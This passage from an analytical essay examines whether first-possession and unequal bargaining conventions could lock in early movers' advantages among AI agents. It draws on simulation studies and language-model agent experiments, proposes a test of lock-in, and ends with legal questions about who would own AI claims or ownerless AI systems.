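Another problem is that stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time as deviations become vanishingly rare, not how soon it gets there. In the cluster example, the easiest transition requires 37.5 percent of early movers to mistakenly offer equal terms in the same round. If each makes this mistake 5 percent of the time, that happens about once in 1,000 rounds with ten early movers, once in 350,000 rounds with 20, and once in 10²³ rounds with 100. Even at a million rounds a second, the last would take more than 3 billion years.

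An unequal convention can last for as long as matters in practice without being stochastically stable. The convention a population starts with may matter more than the one that theory predicts in the long run, a problem that also appears in simulations of how long unequal conventions last. Local networks shorten the wait for a switch to another convention because a change can start with a few neighbors and then spread. Coordination also shortens it, and in experiments with AI populations, a committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention.

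The theory can only rank the conventions that agents have available. Equal terms won in the cluster example because they were an option that both sides understood. Suppose agents play the earlier Hawk-Dove game, with a prize of 4 and a loss of 10, and know only two conventions. Early movers always fight and latecomers yield in one, and the roles are reversed in the other. Under either one, one group gets 4 at every meeting and the other gets nothing.

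The convention that favors early movers breaks down if more than 40 percent of latecomers fight, which leads early movers to yield, or if more than 60 percent of early movers yield, which leads latecomers to fight. The same thresholds apply to the opposite convention, with the groups reversed. If there are 100 early movers and 120 latecomers, at least 49 latecomers must fight at once to overturn the early movers' privilege, but 41 early movers can restore it by fighting at once. The convention that favors the smaller group is stochastically stable, in this case even if deviations are random.

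Grafen's desperado effect could still end the early movers' advantage without any rare coincidence if permanent exclusion leaves latecomers with less than 4 to lose.

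## How arbitrary labels can produce lasting classes

The comparison of equal and unequal conventions started with two groups, early movers and latecomers, whose members could recognize each other. But a population can also divide into winners and losers based on a label unrelated to anyone's preferences or abilities. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) showed this in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, where the label is a color and simulated agents learn from experience how to treat agents of each color.

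### Bargaining from memory

In the model, agents meet in random pairs to divide a resource, and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of it. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent's payoffs are these:

| | The other demands 30 | The other demands 50 | The other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
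| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and expects the next one to behave like one of them picked at random. It usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability, called the noise, it picks a demand at random. Suppose an agent remembers ten opponents, of whom five demanded 30, three demanded 50 and two demanded 70. Demanding 30 would bring it 30, demanding 50 would bring 40 on average, and demanding 70 would bring 35 on average, so it demands 50. On average, each agent bargains once per period.

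When all agents look alike, equal sharing is the only stable convention. But the population can get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which agents remember only demands for 30 and 70. They never demand 50, because every opponent they expect to accept 50 would also accept 70. Some demand 70 and others 30, and their demands mismatch so often that the average share is about a quarter of the resource, half of what equal sharing would give them.

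Random demands for 50 eventually end the fractious state, but the wait grows exponentially with the length of memory and the number of agents. With ten agents and a noise level of 0.1, the wait averaged more than 100,000 periods for a memory of 13 opponents and about a million for a memory of 18.

### Adding a color

Axtell and colleagues then made half of the 100 agents dark and half light. Each agent kept separate memories of 20 dark and 20 light opponents and used the set that matched its current opponent's color. The colors affected nothing else. The noise was 0.2, and each run began from a different random state.

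In one run, agents of both colors shared equally with everyone after 150 periods. In another, agents shared equally within their own color after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who settled for 30. In a third, dark agents had the same advantage after 260 periods and shared equally among themselves, while light agents were stuck in a fractious state with one another. Axtell and colleagues described this as a divided underclass under a unified elite, although every agent was making the demand that seemed best from its own experience.

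The 70–30 division lasts because neither side sees much reason to change. A light agent starts asking for 50 only when more than 60 percent of the dark opponents it remembers (at least 13 of the last 20) would have accepted that. A dark agent gives way sooner, dropping its demand to 50 once six of the last 20 light opponents asked for 50, provided the rest asked for 30.

Equal sharing is harder to upset. An agent used to equal sharing lowers its demand to 30 only after at least nine of its last 20 opponents have demanded 70, and raises it to 70 only after at least 15 have demanded 30. Equal sharing within and between the groups is therefore stochastically stable in the model, provided that agents have long memories and the population is much larger than the memory length.

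Axtell and colleagues left open the question of how long the classes would be expected to last. They did not measure it because the switch to equal sharing was too rare to study, even with ten agents of each color, a memory of ten and a noise of 0.1. Fractious states had ended after about a thousand periods under favorable settings.

### How easily classes arise

We also can't tell from three selected runs how often classes form. In *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (2011), Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues rebuilt the model and confirmed that fractious states last longer when memories are longer. But with 100 agents and a memory of 20, they never saw one color dominate the other, although they had checked with Axtell that they were using the same decision rule. They did see domination, but rarely, with 20 agents, a memory of five and a noise of 0.05.

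Random starts probably push the population towards equal sharing because 50 is the best demand for an agent whose memory contains equal numbers of all three demands. Asking for 50 brings that agent 33 on average, compared with 30 for the low demand and 23 for the high one. This does not hold if memories are so short that many agents begin with a lopsided sample.

Domination became much more common when Poza and colleagues gave the agents a simpler rule, in which each agent expects its next opponent to make the demand that appears most often in its memory. A random memory is then equally likely to lead to any of the three demands. Classes are also harder to end, because a dark agent keeps demanding 70 until 11 of its last 20 light opponents have asked for 50, whereas six were enough under the original rule.

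Agents that deal only with their neighbors can form classes too. Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, placed 100 agents on a grid. Each used the simpler rule and bargained with the eight agents around it. In 81 percent of 10,000 runs, the grid reached one of the patterns that Axtell and colleagues had described. In many of the other runs, separate clusters adopted different patterns. In the earlier replication, dark and light agents each occupied half of a grid and met along two borders. Sometimes the dark agents dominated at one border and the light agents at the other. A developer's agents could similarly get the larger share in one market and the smaller share in another, which would narrow the overall gap even if both conventions lasted.

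*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017) raises a more basic doubt. Its agents remember their own payoffs instead of their opponents' demands. Each agent keeps a score for every demand. At each meeting, all its scores shrink by 5 percent, and it adds its payoff to the score of the demand it made. The probability that it chooses a demand with score J is proportional to exp(βJ), so when β is high, it nearly always picks the demand with the highest score.

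An agent that keeps getting 0.3 of the resource ends up with a score of 0.3/0.05 = 6 for that demand, and one that keeps getting 0.7 ends up with 14. If β is 2 and the other scores have faded to zero, the poorer agent tries a different demand about once in 80,000 choices and the richer one about once in 700 billion. When the poorer agent does try one, it usually gets nothing and goes back to its old demand.

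Once one group dominated the other, this state was stable, but it arose only when one group already leaned towards high demands, never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concluded that this kind of learning preserves and strengthens discrimination that began in some other way, for example through war or invasion. Together with the failed replication, this is a good reason to doubt that classes would often form among AI agents from chance alone, though early movers don't need to rely on chance.

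### Arriving early as a label

An agent's registration date or its developer's name could show others whether it is an early mover. The first latecomers would meet agents that already hold most of the resources and are used to keeping them, which is the kind of initial bias that Weisbuch's model requires.

If agents respond to this label, they are no longer following the first-possession convention. An agent labelled a latecomer might give way even over something it reached first, as black passengers had to on segregated buses. This would make the early movers' advantage last longer. In the earlier example with two sets of 100 sites, agent B caught up with A by arriving first at the second set. B could not have caught up if everyone, including B, had treated it as a latecomer there too.

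Dark and light agents differ only in color, so the division between them would disappear if everyone forgot what the colors had come to mean, but early movers would still have their processors. They could also fall back on those processors if a bargain failed, whereas in the model a failed bargain leaves both sides with nothing. The model therefore probably understates how much early movers could demand. It may also overstate how long latecomers would accept the terms, since it leaves out Grafen's desperado effect.

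Early movers may also have helped build whatever the agents are dividing, in which case a larger share could be fair. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, simulated two identical groups whose members first settle how much each will work on a joint project and then bargain over the result. Nine stable conventions are possible between the groups, and rewards match work in only three. In most versions of the model, the groups were more likely to reach one of the other six. Letting agents base their demands on how much the other had worked did little to help. A larger share for early movers would therefore be weak evidence that they had contributed more.

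Another difference is that Axtell and colleagues let agents split a resource, while a first-possession convention gives all of it to one side. They remark that an indivisible thing, such as a bus seat, becomes divisible if both claimants have an equal chance of getting it. Two agents that want the same hour on a cluster could toss a coin for a 50–50 division, or use a lottery that favors the early mover 70–30. Over 100 hours, a fair coin would usually give each agent between 40 and 60. But the loser of each toss must accept the result, and a latecomer that urgently needs that particular hour may not.

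### When one group is smaller

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, building on work by Justin Bruner, studied what happens when one group is smaller than the other. In *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017), agents start with no memories and then learn much as they do in the model of Axtell and colleagues. Suppose one group has 18 agents and the other has two. Each agent has 19 possible partners. For a member of the small group, 18 of them belong to the other group, compared with only two for a member of the large group. Members of the small group therefore learn about the other group nine times as fast.

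Learning fast was a disadvantage when the lowest possible demand was at least 30 percent of the resource. The minority quickly learned that modest demands were safe, and the majority then learned to exploit this. When the lowest demand was only 10 or 20 percent, the minority did slightly better than the majority, because aggressive demands yielded more at the start and the minority learned to make them sooner. With a lowest demand of 20 percent, this advantage became a disadvantage when agents disliked risk.

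Suspicion of the other group also hurt the minority. When the majority made up 90 percent of the population and agents could demand no less than 30 percent of the resource, the majority ended up with the larger share in about 20 percent of runs if agents began with random demands. This rose to about 85 percent if agents always began by demanding the most from members of the other group. AI agents that favored their own group could have a similar effect.

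People show some sign of the same disadvantage. In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019), 112 participants bargained repeatedly for money in 14 sessions, and members of the smaller groups earned less on average.

This could work against latecomers even though they will probably outnumber early movers in the end, because the convention may form while the first few are arriving and are still the minority. O'Connor discusses a similar situation in workplaces, such as when women entered law and nearly all lawyers were men. In her simulations, if some agents already expected the majority to get more when the groups first met, the minority adapted quickly and the unequal norm became more likely to take hold.

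Once latecomers are the majority, their numbers can hurt them in a different way, because a large group of independent agents is less likely to refuse unequal terms all at once. Group size could therefore work against them both when the convention forms and when they later want to change it. But if many latecomers arrived together, the early movers would be the minority from the start and would be the ones to adapt.

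### When one group remembers more

Early movers also have longer records of past bargains, which could help them much as seeing thousands of customers' requests helps a large cloud provider. O'Connor describes an earlier model by Young in which the group with shorter memories gets the worse division in the long run. If memories differ within a group, the shortest one determines how well the group does. She also describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo in which groups with fewer network connections did worse on average, as their members saw fewer past demands.

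A long memory can also be a handicap in a fight over something indivisible. In *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, a University of Florence working paper, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021) modeled two groups that play Hawk-Dove against each other. Before acting, each agent looks at a random sample of the other group's recent moves, and the groups differ only in the size of that sample.

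Suppose the prize is 4, as in the running example, and one group samples 20 past moves while the other samples ten. One group will end up fighting and getting the prize, while the other yields. The researchers' formulas give the number of deviations needed to switch from one arrangement to the other:

| Damage from losing a fight | Deviations needed for the 20-move group to take over | Deviations needed for the 10-move group to take over |
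|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4 | 6 |
| **5** | 4 | 2 |

The larger sample is an advantage when the damage is more than twice the prize and a disadvantage when it is less. When the damage is 10, agents yield readily. Four unexpected fights in a sample of ten are enough to make an agent yield, whereas a sample of 20 would have to contain eight. The group with the larger sample is therefore less likely to start yielding, and it gets the prize in the long run. When the damage is only 5, agents are quick to fight. Two opponents who yield by mistake are enough to make an agent with a sample of ten start fighting, so the group with the smaller sample gets the prize instead.

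Bilancini and colleagues also let the damage differ between the groups. If both groups take samples of the same size, the one with less to lose relative to the prize gets the prize in the long run. Latecomers could benefit from this without being desperate. If they risked losing 5 and early movers risked losing 10, with samples of ten on each side, two deviations could give latecomers the prize, and it would take six to return it to early movers.

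### What would change for AI agents

None of these models describes agents built on language models, so their consequences for such agents are a matter of inference. Memory and noise probably matter most for how long a convention lasts. Consider again the 70–30 division between dark and light agents. Before it can end, some dark agents normally have to see enough demands for 50 to stop asking for 70. If light agents ask for 50 only by accident, the chance that a particular dark agent's memory contains enough such demands is as follows:

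| Memory | Noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10 opponents** | 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| **20 opponents** | 0.1 | 1 in 25,000 |
| **10 opponents** | 0.01 | 1 in 230,000 |

AI agents that have access to long logs and rarely choose at random should therefore keep whatever convention they have for much longer, whether it is equal or not. Agents that start every task with an empty memory should be less predictable. They might drop an old convention easily, but they could also fall into a new unequal one, as the small populations with short memories did in the replication. If early movers keep logs and latecomers don't, the early movers should gain in bargaining and in fights where the damage is large.

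Software can also get through a long wait much faster than people can. Axtell and colleagues pointed out that no human society could have a million interactions per person. Agents that bargained once a second would reach 100,000 periods in 28 hours and a million in 12 days. But a fractious state in one of the original simulations lasted more than a billion periods, which would still take 32 years at that rate.

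Copies of the same model could shorten the wait further because they may all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose every early mover remembers its last ten latecomers, and all latecomers run on one model, which starts asking for 50 after an update. After three meetings each, the early movers would find it best to offer an even split. The latecomers would have given up 30 in each meeting, or 90 in total, and would recover it within five more meetings.

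Early movers that were all copies of one model could reverse the change by demanding 70 together, but they would need five meetings instead of three. They would give up 250 and need another 13 meetings to earn it back. Shared errors thus make both conventions easier to overturn, and the unequal one is the easier of the two. But the latecomers' copies must keep demanding 50 while getting nothing. If they learn from each failure as quickly as the agents in these models do, they may give up after the first meeting.

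## What experiments with AI agents show so far

No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents built on language models follow a first-possession convention, or whether such a convention would lock in an early lead. Foley and colleagues' agents did learn ownership conventions, but they were simple simulated learners. Researchers have studied parts of the question separately, such as whom models regard as the owner of an object, whether groups of agents form conventions, and how many dissenters it takes to overturn one.

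### The nearest tests

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents that learned by trial and error, without a language model, had to reach a target without colliding. One learned to take the shortest path and the other learned to go around it. Neither had a better starting position, so which agent yielded from then on depended on which happened to find the reward first. The experiment did not involve possession, since neither agent held anything.

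In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one language model agent (the holder) started with $100 and instructions to keep as much as it could, while another (the requester) could only try to persuade it to give some away. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another. After the researchers removed the agents most likely to exaggerate the gap, differences between holders explained 22 percent of the variation in the amount transferred, and differences between requesters explained 4 percent. Further training could make holders more or less likely to refuse a first request, so developers can influence how firmly an agent holds on to what it has. However, the holders were instructed to keep the money, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would follow a first-possession convention.

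Models also played Chicken, a close relative of Hawk-Dove, in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026). The game measured how readily they escalate or concede without possession as a cue.

Speaking first in a conversation seems to give an agent little advantage. In *CalBench* (2026), agents arranged meetings while trying to keep their calendars private. Those that spoke first revealed more private information than the others, and the meetings were about as burdensome for them (1.84 against 1.86). In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed and voted on laws. The first proposer's rule won in 12 percent of runs when the group contained different models, and in 25 percent when all the agents ran on the same one. This is weak evidence about an early claim to a machine, because a first speaker holds nothing that others must take from it.

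### Whom models regard as the owner

Possession can settle a dispute only if both sides agree on whose claim is better. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) described 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 model configurations. For each dispute, respondents divided 100 points among the claimants to show how strongly they thought the thing belonged to each.

Models agreed with one another more than people did. On average, one would have to move about 30 of the 100 points to make two people's answers identical, but only about 17 for two models. This agreement should help agents from different developers avoid conflicts. But the models also divided the points more evenly among the claimants than people did, and two agents can't use an even division to decide which of them should yield. If each thinks it owns half of an indivisible machine, both might refuse to yield.

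In one dispute, someone digs a piece of amber out of the sand, but a wave washes it away before they can pick it up. Another person later finds it and takes it. The typical human answer gave all 100 points to the second person. One group of models gave 60 points to the first person and 40 to the second, while the other group gave 30 to the first and 70 to the second.

People here went strictly by possession, and the first discoverer had never held the amber. Models that judge as these did might give some credit to an early mover that found a resource, or announced a claim to it, without taking possession. But they don't always favor whoever came first. In another dispute, someone inherits a remote cottage, and a stranger who believes it is abandoned lives there for years and repairs it. People gave the heir 89 points, compared with 45 from the models.

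In one dispute, a cottage's neighbors had come to regard a stranger as its owner. Across related disputes, models gave a later holder about 16 points more when others recognized the holder as the owner, while people gave about 4 points less. The disputes also differed in other ways, so recognition may not explain the results. If it does, a public register of claims might influence AI agents more than it would people.

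Xiao and colleagues asked models for opinions about other people's belongings. They did not test whether a model acts on these opinions when its own goal is to get the item.

### Whether agents form conventions

The best-known evidence that language-model agents form conventions comes from the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each meeting, both agents picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of only its own last five meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

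With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a test with only two names, agents kept their first choice 99.4 percent of the time if it had matched their partner's and switched 97.3 percent of the time if it had not.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might only be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They gave the instructions to 14 models. Most identified the task as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many also predicted that the players would converge. They also argued that the simulation made agreement likely anyway, because agents narrowed their options to the last word that had matched.

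Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that, as far as the models could tell, they were facing a single opponent. If each pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A few committed dissenters could also overturn an established letter, and groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned one without any dissenters. Agents reciting the textbook solution would have kept the established letter in both cases.

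The reply is convincing about the naming game, but the objection would be harder to answer in a test of first possession, because training text contains a lot of property law, rules for queues and discussion of Hawk-Dove. Whether agents invent a convention or remember it may not matter much for predicting what they will do at work, since they will have the same training there. It matters more in disputes unlike any in their training text.

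The larger limitation of the naming game is that every agent gains equally from any convention. Under a first-possession convention, a latecomer may get nothing, and an experiment without losers can't show whether latecomers would accept that. The review *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises a similar concern, that agents in this and other simulations have few objectives of their own.

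### Luck, group size and memory

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) explained how agents with no preference come to agree. One agent picks a name roughly at random, and its partner treats the choice as evidence. If an agent is equally likely to use either of two names and moves a fifth of the way toward whatever it hears, hearing one name raises its chance of using that name from 50 to 60 percent. Its next partner is then more likely to adopt the name too.

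With eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winning word varied from run to run. With 800 agents, a weak preference for "Cat" consistently decided the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found the same shift in simulations based on the measured choices of four models (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025). Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. In some cases, the winning word was the one individual agents had initially liked less.

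Early luck often decided the convention in Herrmann and Skyrms's urn model, and these results suggest it would often do so in small groups of AI agents too. In a large group, a slight tendency to respect holders could make the first-possession convention almost certain, while a slight tendency against respecting them could make the reverse convention almost certain. Developers who test agents one at a time, or a few dozen at once, might not anticipate the outcome in a large group.

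*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested seven families of models and found that when a group contains different models, the stronger model's convention takes over. Agents tend to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory. Larger models stick to that name more firmly, so they are slower to switch. Early movers with the best models might therefore be able to set the convention as well as claim the resources.

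Agents' memory and pattern of contacts also affect how they settle on conventions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with 16 agents on eight networks, letting agents remember their last two, five or ten meetings. In decentralized networks, agents with longer memories settled more slowly. In centralized or tightly clustered networks, they settled faster, but often on several competing conventions instead of one.

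The agents' choices fitted fictitious play, a rule under which a player looks at how often its partners made each choice and picks the best reply. Axtell and colleagues gave their dark and light agents a very similar rule. This makes their model a somewhat better guide to AI agents than Weisbuch's, in which agents learn only from their own payoffs and never divide into classes from an unbiased start. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran their simulations on a single language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date.

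### How many dissenters it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. Once every agent had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority that always used another one. A large enough minority converted everyone, but it had to be larger when the established name was one that a group was likely to choose in the first place.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated this kind of test with twelve open-weight models, again using groups of 24. Committed minorities made up 10 to 40 percent of the group, and a convention counted as overturned if the group abandoned it in at least half of the runs.

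| Smallest minority that overturned the convention | Number of models |
|---|---|
| **20 percent** | 2 |
| **30 percent** | 2 |
| **40 percent** | 3 |
| **None of those tested** | 2 |
| **No convention formed** | 2 |
| **Not tested** | 1 |

In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass of dissenters was between 21 and 25 percent. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models. None of the estimates fell in that range, and most were higher.

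A small minority can convert a group even when all names are equally good, because agents have short memories and dissenters never stop using the new name. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 20 percent of the group are dissenters, about 6 percent of the ordinary agents will have met at least three of them in their last five meetings. Those agents switch, which makes the new name more common, so more agents switch. In a large group following this rule, a minority of about 17 percent would eventually convert everyone. With most of the models, it took a larger minority than that to overturn a convention.

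Latecomers would probably find it harder to change a convention than these dissenters did. The dissenters followed a script regardless of their losses, but a latecomer that keeps losing challenges to holders may learn to stop. Holders would also lose by giving way, whereas an agent that switches to an equally good name loses nothing once others have switched. Latecomers do, however, have something to gain from a new convention. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these thresholds may not apply to the strongest models.

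The order in which names were listed affected how quickly conventions formed. Six of the twelve models reached agreement after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which Bin Tareaf's test could detect it. In the five of these whose records survived, agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 meetings. Because all the agents had seen the same list, its order could explain these matches, so Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order. The five models still settled on the same name as before, so they favored the name itself rather than its position. However, they now took 75 to 129 meetings to reach agreement.

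*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) suggests that models may treat the agent named first in a prompt as having higher status. If so, a register that always listed the earliest claimant first could help early movers through its layout alone.

### Labels and observed behavior

Arbitrary labels can divide simulated learners into classes. Language-model agents also favor their own group, but Chen (2026) found in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that they do so mainly by copying what they have seen. Chen put eight agents into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made further decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

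Earlier studies reported strong favoritism from labels alone when agents gave up nothing by being generous. Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed this effect, median favoritism fell from about 6 points out of ten to about 2 once agents could keep points for themselves. Watching ten rounds of play had a larger effect, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended this favoritism to strangers with the same label.

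Chen then replaced the real histories with invented ones. Agents showed little or no favoritism if they had seen everyone share equally or their own group favor the other group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after real play, but favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading an invented history in which each group favored itself.

A new agent would therefore probably copy the behavior in the logs it reads, whether that is latecomers always yielding or agents sharing equally. This means the first few hundred disputes could matter a great deal, as could a developer's choice of which logs to show. However, Chen's agents only gave points away, and they never had to let another agent take something they needed.

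Copying also has limits. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and a member of the other group had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the generous one. A latecomer with a record of fighting back might likewise avoid the treatment that others with its label receive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favoritism toward its own (0.8 points). Training can apparently make an agent adopt some norms more readily than others.

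In another part of the study, three groups started with very unequal wealth. Poor agents favored their own group more than rich agents did, and on 11 of the 15 models the poor group gained more over the ten rounds than the rich one, which narrowed the gap. But agents couldn't buy anything with their wealth in this experiment, so the rich couldn't use it to pull further ahead. Agents also rarely accepted a free chance to join another group. On eight models none did, and on six more at most 10 percent did. Latecomers' agents might be just as reluctant to switch groups.

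### Agents that compete for limited capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested what happens when a resource is scarce and agents have no cue. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request a unit of something like electricity or bandwidth, and the system could serve only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate and knew only how many had made requests in recent rounds.

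Suppose three agents compete for one unit and each requests it with a probability of one third. Two or more will request it, overloading the system, in an average of 26 percent of rounds. The language models overloaded it much more often, in 53.8 percent of rounds with smaller models and 72.5 percent with larger ones, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the game did not reward them for preventing overloads. An agent scored a point if it made a request and the system was not overloaded, or if it stayed away and the system was. With three agents and one unit, an agent's expected score is the same whether it makes a request or stays away, provided the other two each make requests half of the time. If all three do so, the system is overloaded in half of the rounds, which is close to the smaller models' result. The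 larger models' result is more worrying. Mori and Johnson suspect that agents that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time.

The researchers also classified 27 percent of the agents as aggressive, 25 percent as conservative and 48 percent as opportunistic. This could be the start of a division into agents that take and agents that yield. But they had given many of the agents personalities such as "risk-averse" or "optimist", which probably explains some of the differences between them.

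In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of agents shared a resource, and giving some of them privileged access increased over-use by between 304 and 533 percent. The groups' survival rate fell by 35 percent in the mildest version and by 87 percent in the most unequal one. An early mover that only keeps what it holds would do less damage than these privileged agents, but one that can also write the rules for everyone else might resemble them.

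### An experiment that would test lock-in

Researchers could test lock-in directly with a simple game. Suppose 24 agents want 12 machines, and a machine earns its holder 1 point per round. Twelve agents, chosen at random, enter in round 1 and take one machine each. The other 12 enter in round 21 and find none free. From then on, an agent without a machine can challenge a holder. If the holder yields, the challenger gets the machine. If the holder fights, a coin toss decides who gets it and the loser gives up 10 points.

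Claims would be permanent in some runs and lapse every five rounds in others. When claims lapsed, either a lottery would reassign the machines or the holders would renew automatically. A latecomer would lose by fighting for a five-round claim, which is worth at most 5 points, but gain by fighting for a permanent one, which could be worth up to 180. Latecomers that yielded on permanent claims would therefore be deferring to holders against their own interest. Raising the loss for fighting from 10 points to 400 would make yielding the better choice for permanent claims too, and would show whether the agents respond to the stakes at all.

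The researchers would also need to separate the effect of arriving first from the effect of being stronger. They could run the game with the same model for every agent, with a stronger model among the early agents, and with the stronger model among the latecomers. In comparison runs, all 24 agents could enter together, with a lottery for the first claims.

Each kind of lock-in needs its own measure:

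| What might lock in | Measure | Full lock-in | No lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The convention** | Share of latecomers that must challenge in every round before holders start yielding | No share is enough | A small share is enough |
| **The holders** | Machines that early agents hold in round 200 | 12 | About 6 |
| **The gap** | Early agents' average lead in round 200 | 200 points | 20 points |

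The last row assumes no fights. If everyone respects permanent claims, each early agent earns 200 points and each latecomer earns nothing. If lotteries reassign the machines, both groups average 90 points after round 20, so the early agents' only lead is the 20 points they had earned by then. To measure the first kind of lock-in, the researchers would script some latecomers to keep challenging claims. They could also record whether another pattern, such as taking turns, replaces the convention.

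After round 200, researchers could cancel every claim and hand out the machines by lottery, which would give some latecomers a machine for the first time. If those latecomers gave up their machines whenever an early agent challenged them, the group would be treating "latecomer" as a label, much as Axtell and colleagues' agents treated color, instead of deferring to whoever held a machine.

The instructions should avoid words such as "owner" and "property", as Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti's did, and list names and options in a random order for each agent. Some runs should use several hundred agents, because an outcome that varies by chance in a group of 24 may be the same every time in a larger one. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world with scarce food and cells that only one agent can occupy at a time, could later provide a richer setting.

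Three rules for claims, five combinations of models and entry times, and two sizes of loss make 30 versions of the experiment. Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, so with 20 runs of each version, an estimate of how often the convention forms could still be off by about 22 percentage points. With 24 agents and 200 rounds per run, the 600 runs would take about 2.9 million decisions, fewer than the 3.3 million model calls in Chen's study.

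## What early AI systems, their developers and humans could hold

In the proposed experiment, the same early agents play all 200 rounds. Real AI systems rarely stay in use as long as the resources they might claim. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Chen's experiments later that year already used Opus 5.5. A system that its developer retires within months gains little from a claim to processors, so a lasting advantage would have to belong to somebody else.

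### Who would keep the claims

An AI system can't legally keep anything at present. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that it is the property of its owner. It can't make an enforceable contract, so anyone it deals with can refuse to pay. Its owner can take whatever it earns, forbid it to make bargains, or delete it.

When an agent reserves a machine, the claim belongs to the agent's developer or user and outlasts the agent. If a company held a data center for ten years and replaced its model every six months, 20 models would use the machines in turn, but the company would hold them throughout. Researchers who tracked the models would find no lasting holder, so they would have to track owners to see whether the same ones keep their advantage.

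States can be early movers too, and their advantages can pass to companies. Phenomenal World (2026) traces the lasting advantages of private satellite firms to early American dominance in launching satellites and setting the rules for space.

Humans as a group are also early movers, with by far the largest head start. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans own all the computers. If AI systems could claim things for themselves, they would be the latecomers, and respect for first possession would protect what humans already own.

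### AI systems without an owner

An AI system might also lose its owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that gathers articles into a newsletter, sends it to subscribers, collects their payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the program would keep running. Some owners might hide their connection to such a program to avoid taxes or liability for accidents.

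If somebody can still trace the system, Fagan would apply accession, the legal rule that gives a thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In his main case, a company builds an AI system that looks for gaps between patented inventions, and the system uses its discoveries to start its own business. Fagan would give that business to the company, because the company would otherwise have less reason to develop such a system.

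If nobody can trace the system, Fagan would give it to a firm if it runs on that firm's private server, or to whoever first gains decrypted access to it if it runs in a public cloud. He doesn't favor giving it to the cloud provider, which did nothing to attract the system and has no special reason to improve it.

Under this rule, others would race to possess AI systems, and established companies would have a head start because decryption takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Fagan expects specialists to capture systems and sell them to whoever can use them best, and the captors would keep the proceeds.

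Some systems would cost more to capture than they would be worth to their next owner. If one is worth 20 and costs 30 to capture, nobody will capture it without a bounty of more than 10. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay such bounties, including for systems that commit fraud or break into computers. He sees no advantage in making the government the owner by default, because it would still have to capture the system to control it, and without rivals it would have little reason to hurry.

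The rule could also encourage theft. Someone might break into a developer's account, strip a working agent of everything that identified its owner, and present it as ownerless. Laws against hacking currently forbid such captures. Fagan says legislators could change them, but any exception would need a reliable way to tell a lost system from a stolen one.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

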